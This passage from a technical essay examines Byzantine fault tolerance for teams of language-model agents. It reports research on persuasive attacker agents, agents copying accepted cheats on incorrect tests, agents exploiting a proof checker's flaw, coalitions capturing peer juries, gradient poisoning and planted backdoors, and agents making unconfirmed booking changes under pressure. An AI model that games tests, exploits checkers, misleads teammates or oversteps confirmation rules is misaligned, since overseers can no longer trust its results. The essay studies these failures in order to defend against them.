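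SAC clearly fixes this weakness, but these agents may not have gained much from talking to each other. In the math competition, the four GPT-5.6 agents started with every answer right and ended with 93 percent right, so they would have done better to keep their first answers. On the 100 math problems, the weak agents improved from 26 to 34 percent, while the strong ones slipped from 81 to 78 percent. In a test with small Qwen models, both groups improved, the weak agents from 42 to 55 percent and the strong ones from 68 to 72 percent.

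SAC also needs many more model calls than a simple vote. Each agent calls its model once at the start and twice per round, so seven agents make 91 calls to answer one question in six rounds, compared with seven calls for a simple vote.

### What the graph condition proves

Lee and colleagues derive two properties that hold when the network is (f + 1)-robust and no reliable agent has more than f faulty neighbors. They count the weak agents as faulty too, even though these agents follow the protocol, so f was 3 in their experiments.

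The first is that any answer a reliable agent keeps must score at least as high as the lowest score it gives to any reliable agent's answer, including its own. As with the averaging filter, the agent can keep a faulty neighbor's low-scoring answer only after discarding at least one reliable agent's answer that scored no higher. The network's robustness only ensures here that each agent has more than f neighbors, so it always has an answer left to read.

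This doesn't show that the answers it keeps are right. Suppose A, B, C and D use SAC with f = 1. A scores its own answer 0.8 and B's 0.9. C's answer is right but badly explained, so A scores it 0.6. D, the attacker, argues so well for a wrong answer that A scores it 0.95. A discards C's answer and keeps D's, as the algorithm requires, and the property still holds.

The second property is that after every agent discards up to f neighbors, at least one agent can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. That agent may be faulty, so the property doesn't guarantee that the reliable agents stay connected to one another, although Lee and colleagues conclude that it does. In a fully connected team of seven with f = 3, a reliable agent has three reliable neighbors and three faulty ones. If it gives the reliable ones the lowest scores, it discards all three and hears only from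 the faulty ones.

Neither property guarantees that the agents will agree. As in the number games, a language model writes each new answer, so the convergence proofs for averaging don't apply. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that SAC's robustness in practice depends on how well the agents can judge answers. They tested only one kind of attack, in which the malicious agent gives an answer to an unrelated question, and such an answer should be easy to recognize as wrong.

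### Separate evaluators

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a leaderless system in which a separate group does the judging. It was a response to designs in which the team votes on one leader's proposal. Those designs can waste rounds on faulty leaders or accept a mediocre answer when a better one is available.

In DecentLLMs, several workers answer the question independently and send their answers to all the evaluators, using a broadcast protocol that prevents a worker from sending different answers to different evaluators. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, covering faults such as invented facts and bad logic. The evaluators share their scores and combine them using the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' sets of scores. Like an ordinary median, it limits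 how far a few extreme scores can move the result. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times, compared with 64 and 50 for two leader-based methods. But Jo and Park simulated those methods by assuming that the leader's answer ranked about a third or halfway down the list of answers. A real leader would sometimes propose a better answer, so the comparison probably exaggerates DecentLLMs' advantage.

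They then added faulty evaluators to eight honest ones. The faulty evaluators gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. The team still chose a correct answer with six faulty evaluators but chose the bad one with seven, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest. The seven gave identical scores while the honest ones disagreed, and a geometric median can fall in a tight cluster of scores even when most scores lie outside it.

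The honest evaluators also made mistakes. In one example, a wrong answer got a combined score of 83.0 out of 100 and a correct one got 55.6. The faulty workers' answers were easier to judge. They contained advertisements and randomly altered numbers, and Jo and Park note that these clear signs of malicious content helped the evaluators give them low scores.

### Fooling the judge

The three methods place their trust in different agents, so an attacker has to do different things to defeat them:

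| Method | Who judges an answer | How an attacker could win |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | The agent that sent it, or a probe of that agent | Claim to be certain, or falsify the probe's readings |
| Lee and colleagues | Each agent that receives it | Write a wrong answer that the receivers rate highly |
| Jo and Park | A separate group of evaluators | Convince enough evaluators, or control nearly half of them |

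Moving the judgment away from the sender is an improvement, because a sender can easily lie about its confidence. But the other two methods still fail if a wrong answer looks convincing. Using several evaluators helps only if they don't all accept the same wrong argument, and different models often make the same mistakes.

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, tested this kind of attack. Three honest agents running a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model debated exam questions with an attacker that used a smaller model trained to persuade them. Four members with one attacker is within the classical limit. The table shows how often the honest agents' final answers were right:

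| Defense | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Confidence weighting | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| SAC | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| A version of the averaging filter | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Training the honest agents to resist | 71.3% | 68.8% |

SAC had held up well against false confidence, but here it recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. The attacker's messages were well written and relevant, so filtering out bad-looking answers wasn't enough. A language model that monitored the debates identified the attacker only 13 percent of the time. When there was no attacker, it still accused a participant in 20.5 percent of debates.

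Training worked much better. Ju and colleagues collected debates in which the attacker tried to persuade the honest agents, then trained the agents to prefer the answers they gave when no attacker was present. The trained agents also resisted a different persuasive attacker from earlier research, scoring 68.1 percent against it, while untrained agents scored 42.8 percent.

This training rewards an agent for sticking to its answer whether or not the answer is right, so it could make agents too stubborn to accept a good correction. There is no sign of this in the results without an attack, where accuracy rose slightly. Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the attacker against the hardened agents, which leaves a bigger uncertainty because a retrained attacker might find arguments that still work.

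## Does the number of faulty agents stay fixed once agents influence one another?

Classical proofs assume that messages can't turn an honest member into a faulty one. If D sends A a false vote, A may record it but keeps running its own program. A language-model agent reads its teammates' messages alongside its own instructions, so a message from D can change how A behaves from then on. If A sees D break a rule and does the same, the team has two faulty agents instead of one.

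### Adversaries that choose, move and get evicted

Long before language models, researchers had studied faults that appear or move during a run.

An *adaptive* adversary chooses its victims as the run goes on, up to a total of f. This makes no difference to a deterministic protocol such as OM(m), whose guarantee covers every set of f faulty members and anything they might do, including behaving well until the adversary takes them over. But an adaptive adversary can defeat protocols that rely on a random draw. Suppose 1,000 agents pick ten at random to decide for everyone. An adversary that must corrupt 100 agents before the draw will control one of the ten on average. If it can wait until after the draw, it can control all ten by corrupting only those agents.

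A *mobile* adversary moves from member to member. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, modeled faults that spread through a synchronous network like a computer virus. They assumed defenders can detect infected machines as fast as the virus infects new ones. The virus can then infect up to a constant fraction of the machines in any round, and over time it may infect every machine.

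Castro and Liskov later added periodic recovery to PBFT. Each replica regularly restarts from a clean copy of its program and checks its data against the others', even if nothing suggests it is faulty. With recovery, f limits how many replicas can become faulty within one window of time, rather than over the system's whole life. Four replicas could survive hundreds of faults over the years, as long as no two occurred within the same window.

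All three models limit how many members the adversary can control at once. When agents copy each other, the number of new faults depends on how many agents are already faulty, and nobody has set a limit on that.

### One accepted cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how readily agents copy a teammate that cheats. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, on a total of 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round. Every agent got a programming problem, usually with one incorrect test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent that cheated to pass the incorrect test broke an explicit rule, so it counts as faulty in the sense used here.

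Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. Software marked code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

One cheat was usually enough, although models differed a lot:

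| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first figure is high probably because these agents were told that code passing the tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they were told this and given an empty record, and 4 of 68 cheated when they were not told this. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

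Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating, because they could still learn how to do it from the record. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. When the record didn't show whether the cheat had passed, 61 of 80 agents copied it when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Once the software had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

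Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors without labels, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

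Imitation can't explain all of this cheating. At the start, only the planted cheater's six neighbors could have seen its code, and they make up at most 3 percent of the 191 agents that Vaid hadn't planted. Most of the first 11 percent must have cheated for another reason. A separate experiment suggests that some agents cheat after seeing honest teammates fail the test. On a second problem, nobody cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends on the task as well as the model.

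### Crossing the one-third line

Suppose a team has 100 agents, so it can tolerate 33 faulty ones, and it starts with 11 cheaters. In each round, every honest agent reads the work of one random teammate. If that teammate cheated, the agent copies it half the time. On average, the number of cheaters grows like this:

| Round | Cheaters | Within the limit of 33? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | Yes |
| 1 | 16 | Yes |
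| 2 | 23 | Yes |
| 3 | 31 | Yes |
| 4 | 42 | No |

The first three rounds are close to what happened in Vaid's networks, although the rule for copying is invented. The team wouldn't necessarily fail in round 4, because a copied cheat is milder than equivocation. But the classical guarantee would no longer apply, even though the team would have met its conditions in the first few rounds.

Now suppose the team also restores a share r of its cheaters to honest behavior in each round. If β is the chance of copying a cheat, the number of cheaters stops growing when

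> r = β(1 − f/n)

To hold f/n below a third, r has to be more than two thirds of β. With β at one half, the team must restore more than a third of its cheaters every round:

| Cheaters restored per round | Where the number settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 20% | 60 |
| 34% | 32 |
| 40% | 20 |
| 50% or more | 0 |

If the team can't tell who has cheated, it can restart agents at random, but it must restart more than a third of the whole team each round, which would be very disruptive. Reducing β is easier. In Vaid's experiment, one early warning cut copying to about a fifth of its previous level. If it did the same here, β would fall to 0.1 and the team would need to restore only about 7 percent of its cheaters per round.

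These are averages, and a small team can exceed its limit by chance. A team of ten with two cheaters is within its limit of three, but under the same rule it has a 22 percent chance of going above three in a single round.

Restarting a language-model agent removed most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat in one experiment. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. But a fresh agent that joins the old team will read the old record, whereas a PBFT replica restarts from a clean program. If the accepted cheat is still in the record, the agent will probably copy it, so the team has to clean up the record too.

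### A hundred agents and a flawed checker

A team can also lose control while far fewer than a third of its agents are cheating. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents could message each other, and every accepted proof went into a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating and said it would earn no credit.

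In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used the flaw to "solve" the other 34.

| What the agents did | Share |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw readily | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

Some of the agents that gave in had seen false proofs enter the library and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Others had lost problems they were still working on to cheaters. The objectors could not withdraw false proofs, but they warned their peers, filed bug reports and demanded that the organizers take away the cheaters' credit. One announced that it would stop proving anything until someone restored the rules.

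Only 14 agents cheated, well under the limit of 33. The limit gave no protection because the agents never voted, and a single agent could close a problem if the checker accepted its proof. If each proof had also needed 67 approvals, the cheaters would have had to win over at least 53 of the other 86 agents, 24 of which were objecting. Requiring approvals would also have made honest work much slower.

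### Who sits on the jury?

A second DeepMind paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, appeared on December 4, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, the study again used 100 agents and 71 conjectures, in more than 200 simulations, mostly with Gemini 4 models. This time, agents could review each other's work and impose sanctions. They retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing any honest agents, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other. In simulations where agents lacked these powers, 44 to 50 percent of all proofs were fraudulent.

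Expelling a faulty agent helps the team as recovery would, but if the jury mistakenly expels an honest one, it harms the team as an attack would. Suppose a team has ten agents and three are faulty, the most it can tolerate. If the jury expels a faulty agent, nine agents remain, which is more than the seven needed to tolerate the two that are still faulty. If it expels an honest agent, nine remain, which is one fewer than the ten needed to tolerate three faulty agents.

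EconoTimes reports that the system broke down because a dishonest coalition of about half the agents could take over the juries and use them to remove honest agents. To see why the coalition's size matters so much, suppose each jury has five members drawn at random and decides by majority. A coalition with 10 percent of the agents would control about 1 percent of juries. With a third of the agents it would control 21 percent, and with half it would control 50 percent. Each honest agent it expelled would increase its share of the remaining agents and make the next jury easier to control.

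Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted these takeovers better, but the team then depends on the jurors staying honest while they read the same persuasive messages as everyone else.

### Tipping a convention

Agents can influence one another without cheating or lying. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a convention. In their simulations, pairs of agents each chose one of two words and scored if they matched. Each agent based its choice on its last five interactions. All the agents started with the same word, except for a committed minority that always used the other. The threshold was the smallest minority that changed the convention in at least half of runs.

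The answer depended heavily on where the committed agents were. The table shows median thresholds for 10,000 agents in a network with a few highly connected hubs. The last column multiplies each threshold by the approximate number of links the committed agents had.

| Position of committed agents | Share of agents needed | Approximate share of all link ends |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 16% |
| Random | 16% | 16% |
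| Agents with the fewest links | 35% | 16% |

The committed agents hold about the same share of the network's connections at all three thresholds, even though the thresholds themselves are very different. The outcome seems to depend on how often the other agents meet the committed ones. A designer who counts only agents would therefore misjudge the danger from a few well-connected ones. The f-local limit for the averaging filter also takes connections into account, because a faulty hub counts toward the limit of every agent it is linked to.

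One third has no special significance here, because these agents imitate each other instead of running a Byzantine protocol. The models also differed widely, which the overall medians don't show. With random placement in this network, overturning the word that the population preferred took a median of 15 percent of the agents when they were based on GPT-4o and 37 percent when they were based on QwQ-32B. All four models in the study are now old. Instead of calling them live, Passaro and colleagues used tables of each model's choices for every possible memory, which makes simulations of this size practical but limits them to very simple conversations.

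### One stubborn agent

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, used Friedkin–Johnsen dynamics, in which agents keep some attachment to their starting opinions, to work out how much influence a single attacker can have. In the long run, each honest agent's opinion is

> (1 − ψ) × its starting opinion + ψ × the weighted average of the opinions it hears

where ψ measures how easily others sway it. The attacker never changes its opinion. If ψ is 1, every honest agent eventually adopts the attacker's opinion, however many of them there are. Plain averaging has the same weakness.

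A little stubbornness helps, but how much depends on the network. If ψ is 0.8 and agents listen to all their neighbors equally, the formulas give the attacker this much weight in the group's average final opinion:

| Attacker's position | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Center of a star, where all messages pass through it | 82% | 80% |
| Anywhere in a fully connected network | 38% | 5% |
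| Edge of a star | 25% | 3% |

Adding honest agents weakens the attacker unless it is at the center. Many agent teams have a central coordinator, so this exception is important.

Abedini and colleagues report that the model closely matches how language-model agents change their opinions, but other work gives reasons for doubt. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that the model keeps every opinion within the range of the starting opinions, whereas Dhayalkar found that language models often move outside the range of the opinions they have just seen. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds a term for biases unrelated to an agent's starting opinion. The model is probably better for comparing network designs than for predicting what a particular team will decide.

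Besides adding agents, a designer can make each agent more stubborn or have it trust suspicious teammates less. Stubborn agents have more trouble reaching agreement, so Abedini and colleagues prefer to adjust trust as the discussion goes on. They report that this works even against attackers that adapt to it. But the agents must notice which teammates deserve less trust, and the monitor in Ju and colleagues' debates rarely did.

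## Which guarantees hold for teams whose behavior is learned?

Impossibility results apply to trained teams because they cover every algorithm a team could run, and training produces an algorithm in the broad sense of a rule for turning messages into actions. A positive result covers only one particular algorithm, so it doesn't apply to a trained team unless the agents run that algorithm.

### No training gets around the limits

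In the usual model of a protocol, which *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (2026) also uses, each member is a machine that turns its state and incoming messages into a new state and new messages. A language-model agent fits this description. Its state is its instructions and the conversation so far, its weights set the probability of each possible reply, and a random draw picks one. The ring-of-six proof of the one-third limit doesn't depend on how the machines work internally, so it also covers language-model agents.

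The agents choose their words partly at random, so the limit for randomized protocols applies. If three agents exchange unsigned private messages and one may be faulty, training cannot guarantee more than a 2/3 chance of reaching both agreement and validity.

A private code developed during joint training would not protect agents from a faulty teammate, because that teammate would have the code too. Training would have to give each agent a mark that its teammates can recognize but can't copy, which amounts to a signature.

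*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that classical models often assume well-defined types of failure, while a language model's failures can be semantic and probabilistic. The impossibility results still hold, because Byzantine faults already include every kind of failure.

The limits do have conditions, and some teams fall outside them:

- The agents may not need each other's inputs, as when each can solve the same math problem alone.
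- The faulty agents may be unable to equivocate, for example because everyone reads the same message board. Signatures also help if messages arrive on time.
- The result may cover only some algorithms. Vaidya and colleagues' condition for averaging networks applies to agents whose next value depends only on their current value and the latest messages. An agent that remembers earlier rounds might succeed in a network that fails this condition, although it would still need the connectivity in Dolev's theorem. Similarly, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's theorem doesn't cover agents that make random choices, but random wording alone won't ensure that they ever decide.

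### What good test results show

Even when a suitable algorithm exists, training may not find it, just as instructions alone often weren't enough in Anand and Pappas's experiments.

Trained agents can still do very well in tests. Ju and colleagues' hardened agents kept nearly all their accuracy against two persuasive attackers, but this is evidence only about those two. A designer could repeatedly train new attackers against the team and then retrain the team. That should make the team harder to defeat, but a guarantee must also cover attacks that nobody found.

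A learned protocol can have a guarantee if someone can prove it correct, regardless of how it was found. *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* presents GGMS, a method that searches for such protocols in synchronous networks with a bounded number of members. Asking GPT and Gemini for a protocol was less reliable. They could recall a known consensus algorithm, but they often failed on their first attempt at a less familiar task, in which either all members carry out a transaction or none do.

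### When actions serve as messages

Some learned teams exchange no messages. Suppose A, B, C and D are warehouse robots that must all leave by the same door, and each can only watch the others move. Their movements serve as messages. If every robot can see the whole floor, D can't appear to head north to A and south to B. Visible movement therefore works like the wireless broadcasts that Pirani and colleagues contrast with private links. With full visibility and a fixed timetable, 2f + 1 robots can be enough to tolerate f faulty ones, instead of 3f + 1.

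Equivocation becomes possible again when the robots have only partial visibility. If shelves block some of the views, D can head north where only A sees it, then south where only B does. D can also equivocate by accident. If it stops near the middle of the floor, A's camera may register it slightly to the north and B's slightly to the south, much as two of SIFT's detectors could register one weak pulse differently. The robots could compare what they saw, but a movement carries no signature, so A can't prove to C what D did. They would therefore be exchanging unsigned reports and would need four members to tolerate one fault.

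Actions also have effects that messages don't. The other robots can ignore a false number, but not a robot parked in the doorway.

### Averaging what the agents learn

One way to recover a guarantee is to build resilient averaging into training. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Suppose each agent in a network has a private reward, and the team's goal is to maximize the average of these rewards. In consensus-based actor-critic learning, each agent keeps its own estimates of the team's average reward and of how good each situation is for the team. After every step, it adjusts the estimates using its own reward, then averages their parameters with those of its neighbors' estimates.

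Plain averaging is vulnerable when behavior is learned, too. In *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) cite their earlier finding that a single selfish agent can lead all the others to learn policies that serve its own goal.

Trimming each parameter separately, as W-MSR would, doesn't fully solve this. In an example from Figura and colleagues, three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one situation and −3, −2 and −1 in another. Each agent learns two parameters, the average reward in the first situation (actually 2) and the change in average reward from the first situation to the second (actually −4). An attacker keeps sending 5 and −10. Even with trimming, the honest agents' estimate for the first situation rose above 3, the highest reward any of them received there.

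Figura and colleagues' solution reduces each neighbor's message to one number. All the agents describe the current situation with the same list of features, φ, and their estimates are weighted sums of these features. An honest learning step can therefore move the parameters only in the direction of φ, by an amount that depends on how wrong the agent's estimate was. An agent can work out a neighbor's error from the parameters the neighbor sends:

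> error ≈ φ · (neighbor's new parameters − own parameters) / (α‖φ‖²)

Here α is the size of the learning step. The agent applies W-MSR's trimming to these errors, averages the rest, and uses the average to move its own parameters along φ. Even if an attacker sends a thousand parameters, they affect the result only through one number, so the network doesn't need to be more robust when there are more parameters.

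Figura and colleagues prove that the honest agents' estimates converge to a common bounded value, and that their policies end up in a bounded neighborhood of a local optimum. The proof requires:

- at most f Byzantine agents in a (2f + 1)-robust network
- agents that can all see the full situation and everyone's actions
- estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features, which rules out neural networks
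- attackers whose own behavior eventually settles down

Figura and colleagues also built a version for neural networks, but the proof doesn't cover it.

Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that the size of a bounded neighborhood is generally hard to determine and that attackers may still do substantial damage within it. Their own method reaches exactly the same result as training without an attack. Each agent also passes on what its neighbors sent, so the others can compare several copies of each message and identify the reliable ones. However, the guarantee covers only attacks on communication. It assumes that every agent is honest and that the attacker can only alter or block up to a fixed number of transmissions per step. They cite a proof that learning the best policy is generally impossible if agents may be Byzantine.

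### Combining gradients

Engineers also split the training of a single model among many machines, called workers. In each round, every worker computes a *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how to change the model's parameters to reduce its errors. A central server combines the gradients and updates the model.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a server that averages workers' gradients, with any nonzero weights, can't tolerate even one Byzantine worker. Suppose nine honest workers send 1 for some parameter. The tenth can make the average any number it chooses. For example, it can send −19 to make the average −1.

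They propose a rule called Krum, which picks a single worker's gradient:

1. For each gradient, the server finds the n − f − 2 other gradients closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to them.
3. It uses the gradient with the lowest total.

The server counts only the closest gradients because otherwise one attacker could shift the group's center by sending a distant gradient, and an accomplice could send the new center, which the server would select.

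Krum needs more than 2f + 2 workers to tolerate f faulty ones, so nearly half the workers can be faulty. It can exceed the one-third limit because all gradients go to a single trusted server, which leaves workers no way to send different gradients to different recipients. Krum's proof also assumes that the honest gradients come from the same distribution and contain little noise. For ten workers with three faulty, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the true gradient to be more than nine times as long as the typical error in one worker's estimate. Larger batches reduce the noise, but the true gradient shrinks toward zero as training converges, so the condition eventually fails.

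In practice, many engineers prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give the first proof that it is robust. They measure a rule by its worst squared distance from the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest gradients. No rule can get this ratio below

> f / (n − 2f)

With ten workers, three of them faulty, that is 0.75. Bareilles and colleagues bound MultiKrum's ratio between 3 and about 7.8 when it averages seven gradients. The error is therefore limited, but it can be several times the honest workers' variance.

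### Small lies

An attacker can exploit this room for error. In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), corrupt workers sent values that differed from the honest average by no more than normal variation. This defeated Krum, trimmed averages, and Bulyan, a defense that combines the two. Shifting each parameter by one standard deviation was sometimes enough. With 20 percent of workers corrupt, the attack degraded an image classifier's accuracy by 50 percent. The attackers didn't need to see the honest workers' data, because they could estimate the normal variation from their own.

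*Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example of how a median can fail. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which came from an honest worker but has the opposite sign from the honest average, so it moves the model in the wrong direction. A network of thermometers can accept any value in the honest range, but training needs a value that improves the model.

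### When honest workers have different data

The problem is worse when honest workers have different data, as when phones train a shared model on their owners' photos. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) explains why with an example in which half the workers send 1 and half send −1. The true average is about 0, but Krum and the median return 1 or −1 and ignore half the data.

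They also devised a *mimic attack*, in which every corrupt worker copies one honest worker. No filter can tell the copies from the original, and together they give that worker's data too much influence. Their remedy, *bucketing*, puts the gradients into random pairs and averages each pair before applying the usual rule. This makes the honest inputs more alike, but it can double the share of inputs that an attacker affects. The table shows accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits when workers had different data:

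| Rule | No attackers, some digits rare | Mimic attack by 5 of 25 workers | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median of each parameter | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% | 91.2% |

Plain averaging did best here, but only because this attack wasn't aimed at it. One worker sending enormous numbers would have ruined it.

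Bucketing can't remove the error entirely, because the server can't always tell whether an unusual gradient comes from an attacker or from an honest worker with rare and valuable data. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the remaining error can be at least proportional to δζ², where δ is the share of corrupt workers and ζ² measures how much the honest gradients differ. Training for longer doesn't help. The exception is a model large enough to fit every honest worker's data perfectly. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero at the best solution, so late attacks are easier to detect, and training can reach the optimum if the honest workers' differences are small enough.

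Different data can also reduce the number of faulty workers that any method can tolerate. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, let the honest workers' disagreement grow with the size of the overall gradient, at a rate B. They prove that the faulty share must be less than

> 1 / (2 + B²)

This is one half if B is 0, one third if B is 1, and one sixth if B is 2. The proof resembles the ring argument because it describes two situations, with different honest workers, that no algorithm can tell apart.

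### After training ends

These guarantees cover only training. Figura and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks after training, and they assume that the attackers' behavior eventually stabilizes. A deployed team may face an attacker that behaved well throughout training and then changed.

The guarantees also concern average performance, which a rare failure hardly affects even if an attacker can trigger it at will. Baruch and colleagues used corrupt workers to plant *backdoors* in image classifiers, so that a chosen image or pattern caused a chosen wrong answer. Accuracy on ordinary images did not suffer, so a team that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

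### A fixed protocol around the model

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and enforces the rules with ordinary software around it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a software library that does this for a single agent. The developer writes a protocol that divides a task into states and specifies which tools the agent may use in each. On every turn, the software offers the model only the permitted tools and blocks any other call before it takes effect. It also rejects protocols with dead ends, so a permitted route to some final outcome always exists.

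Sikaroudi tested it on 50 simulated airline tasks, in which the agent had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. The simulated customers first refused to give one, saying things like "just do it and stop asking". The standard agent had the rule only in its instructions:

| Model | Agent | Tasks completed successfully | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
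| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 of 128 |

The differences in task success weren't statistically significant. The zeros were certain in advance, because the software and the scoring used the same test for a "yes". How often the standard agents broke the rule under pressure is more informative. With cooperative customers, Haiku never broke it. In the first Haiku run, the benchmark's own scoring gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks in which the agent broke the rule by making an unconfirmed change, because the booking ended up as expected.

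Software similar to Concordat could make a team agree, though Concordat itself doesn't. Suppose each database agent's software asks its model once for "upgrade" or "wait", records the answer, and then runs the two-round vote itself. If the model doesn't answer in time, the software records "wait". The model can't skip a round, give A and B different answers, or change its vote after reading a persuasive message. Each honest agent therefore runs the algorithm in the theorem, and the guarantee applies as long as at most one agent's software is faulty. Anand and Pappas's filter left more to the model, which still chose the next number.

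D's model must not be able to edit the software's code or use the signing key directly. If it can do either, D can again do anything.

Even then, the protocol secures only the form of the messages. As Sikaroudi points out, Concordat's test would accept "yes, but not that one" as consent. A button would fix that problem, but many false messages are well formed. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the attackers that defeated confidence weighting sent a confidence score of 1.0, which was valid in form but false. Such software also doesn't solve the Honest Quorum Problem, since it would still count the models' mistaken votes.

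The table lists the main classical guarantees and shows whether a learned team meets their assumptions. A "wrapper" is software outside the model that enforces a protocol.

| Guarantee | Assumption it needs | Does a learned team meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents all decide the same value | Enough honest members, all running a suitable algorithm | With a wrapper that runs the algorithm |
| Every honest agent eventually decides | A suitable algorithm, and a limit on delays, at least eventually | With a wrapper that sets deadlines and default answers, if the network has such a limit |
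| If all honest agents want the same plan, the team adopts it | A suitable algorithm, and a way to tell when two answers are the same | With a wrapper that runs the algorithm and restricts answers to a fixed list |
| Any plan the team adopts passes an outside test | A test that gives every honest agent the same result | With a wrapper if a program can run the test; not at all if it takes judgment |
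| All copies of a program stay identical | A deterministic program | With a wrapper that gives every copy the same recorded model output |
| Nobody can forge an honest agent's message | Secret signing keys | With a wrapper that keeps the keys from the model |
| No member can tell different members different things | A channel that everyone sees in full | By default if the team uses only such a channel |
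| Honest agents' numbers converge within their original range | A robust network, and agents that trim and average | With a wrapper that calculates each new number |
| Training ends near the best result | Few faulty workers, little noise and similar data | With robust aggregation, apart from a remaining error; not at all for behavior after deployment |
| No more than f members fail together | Failures that are independent or have a known limit | Not at all for the models' judgment, because one input can mislead them all |
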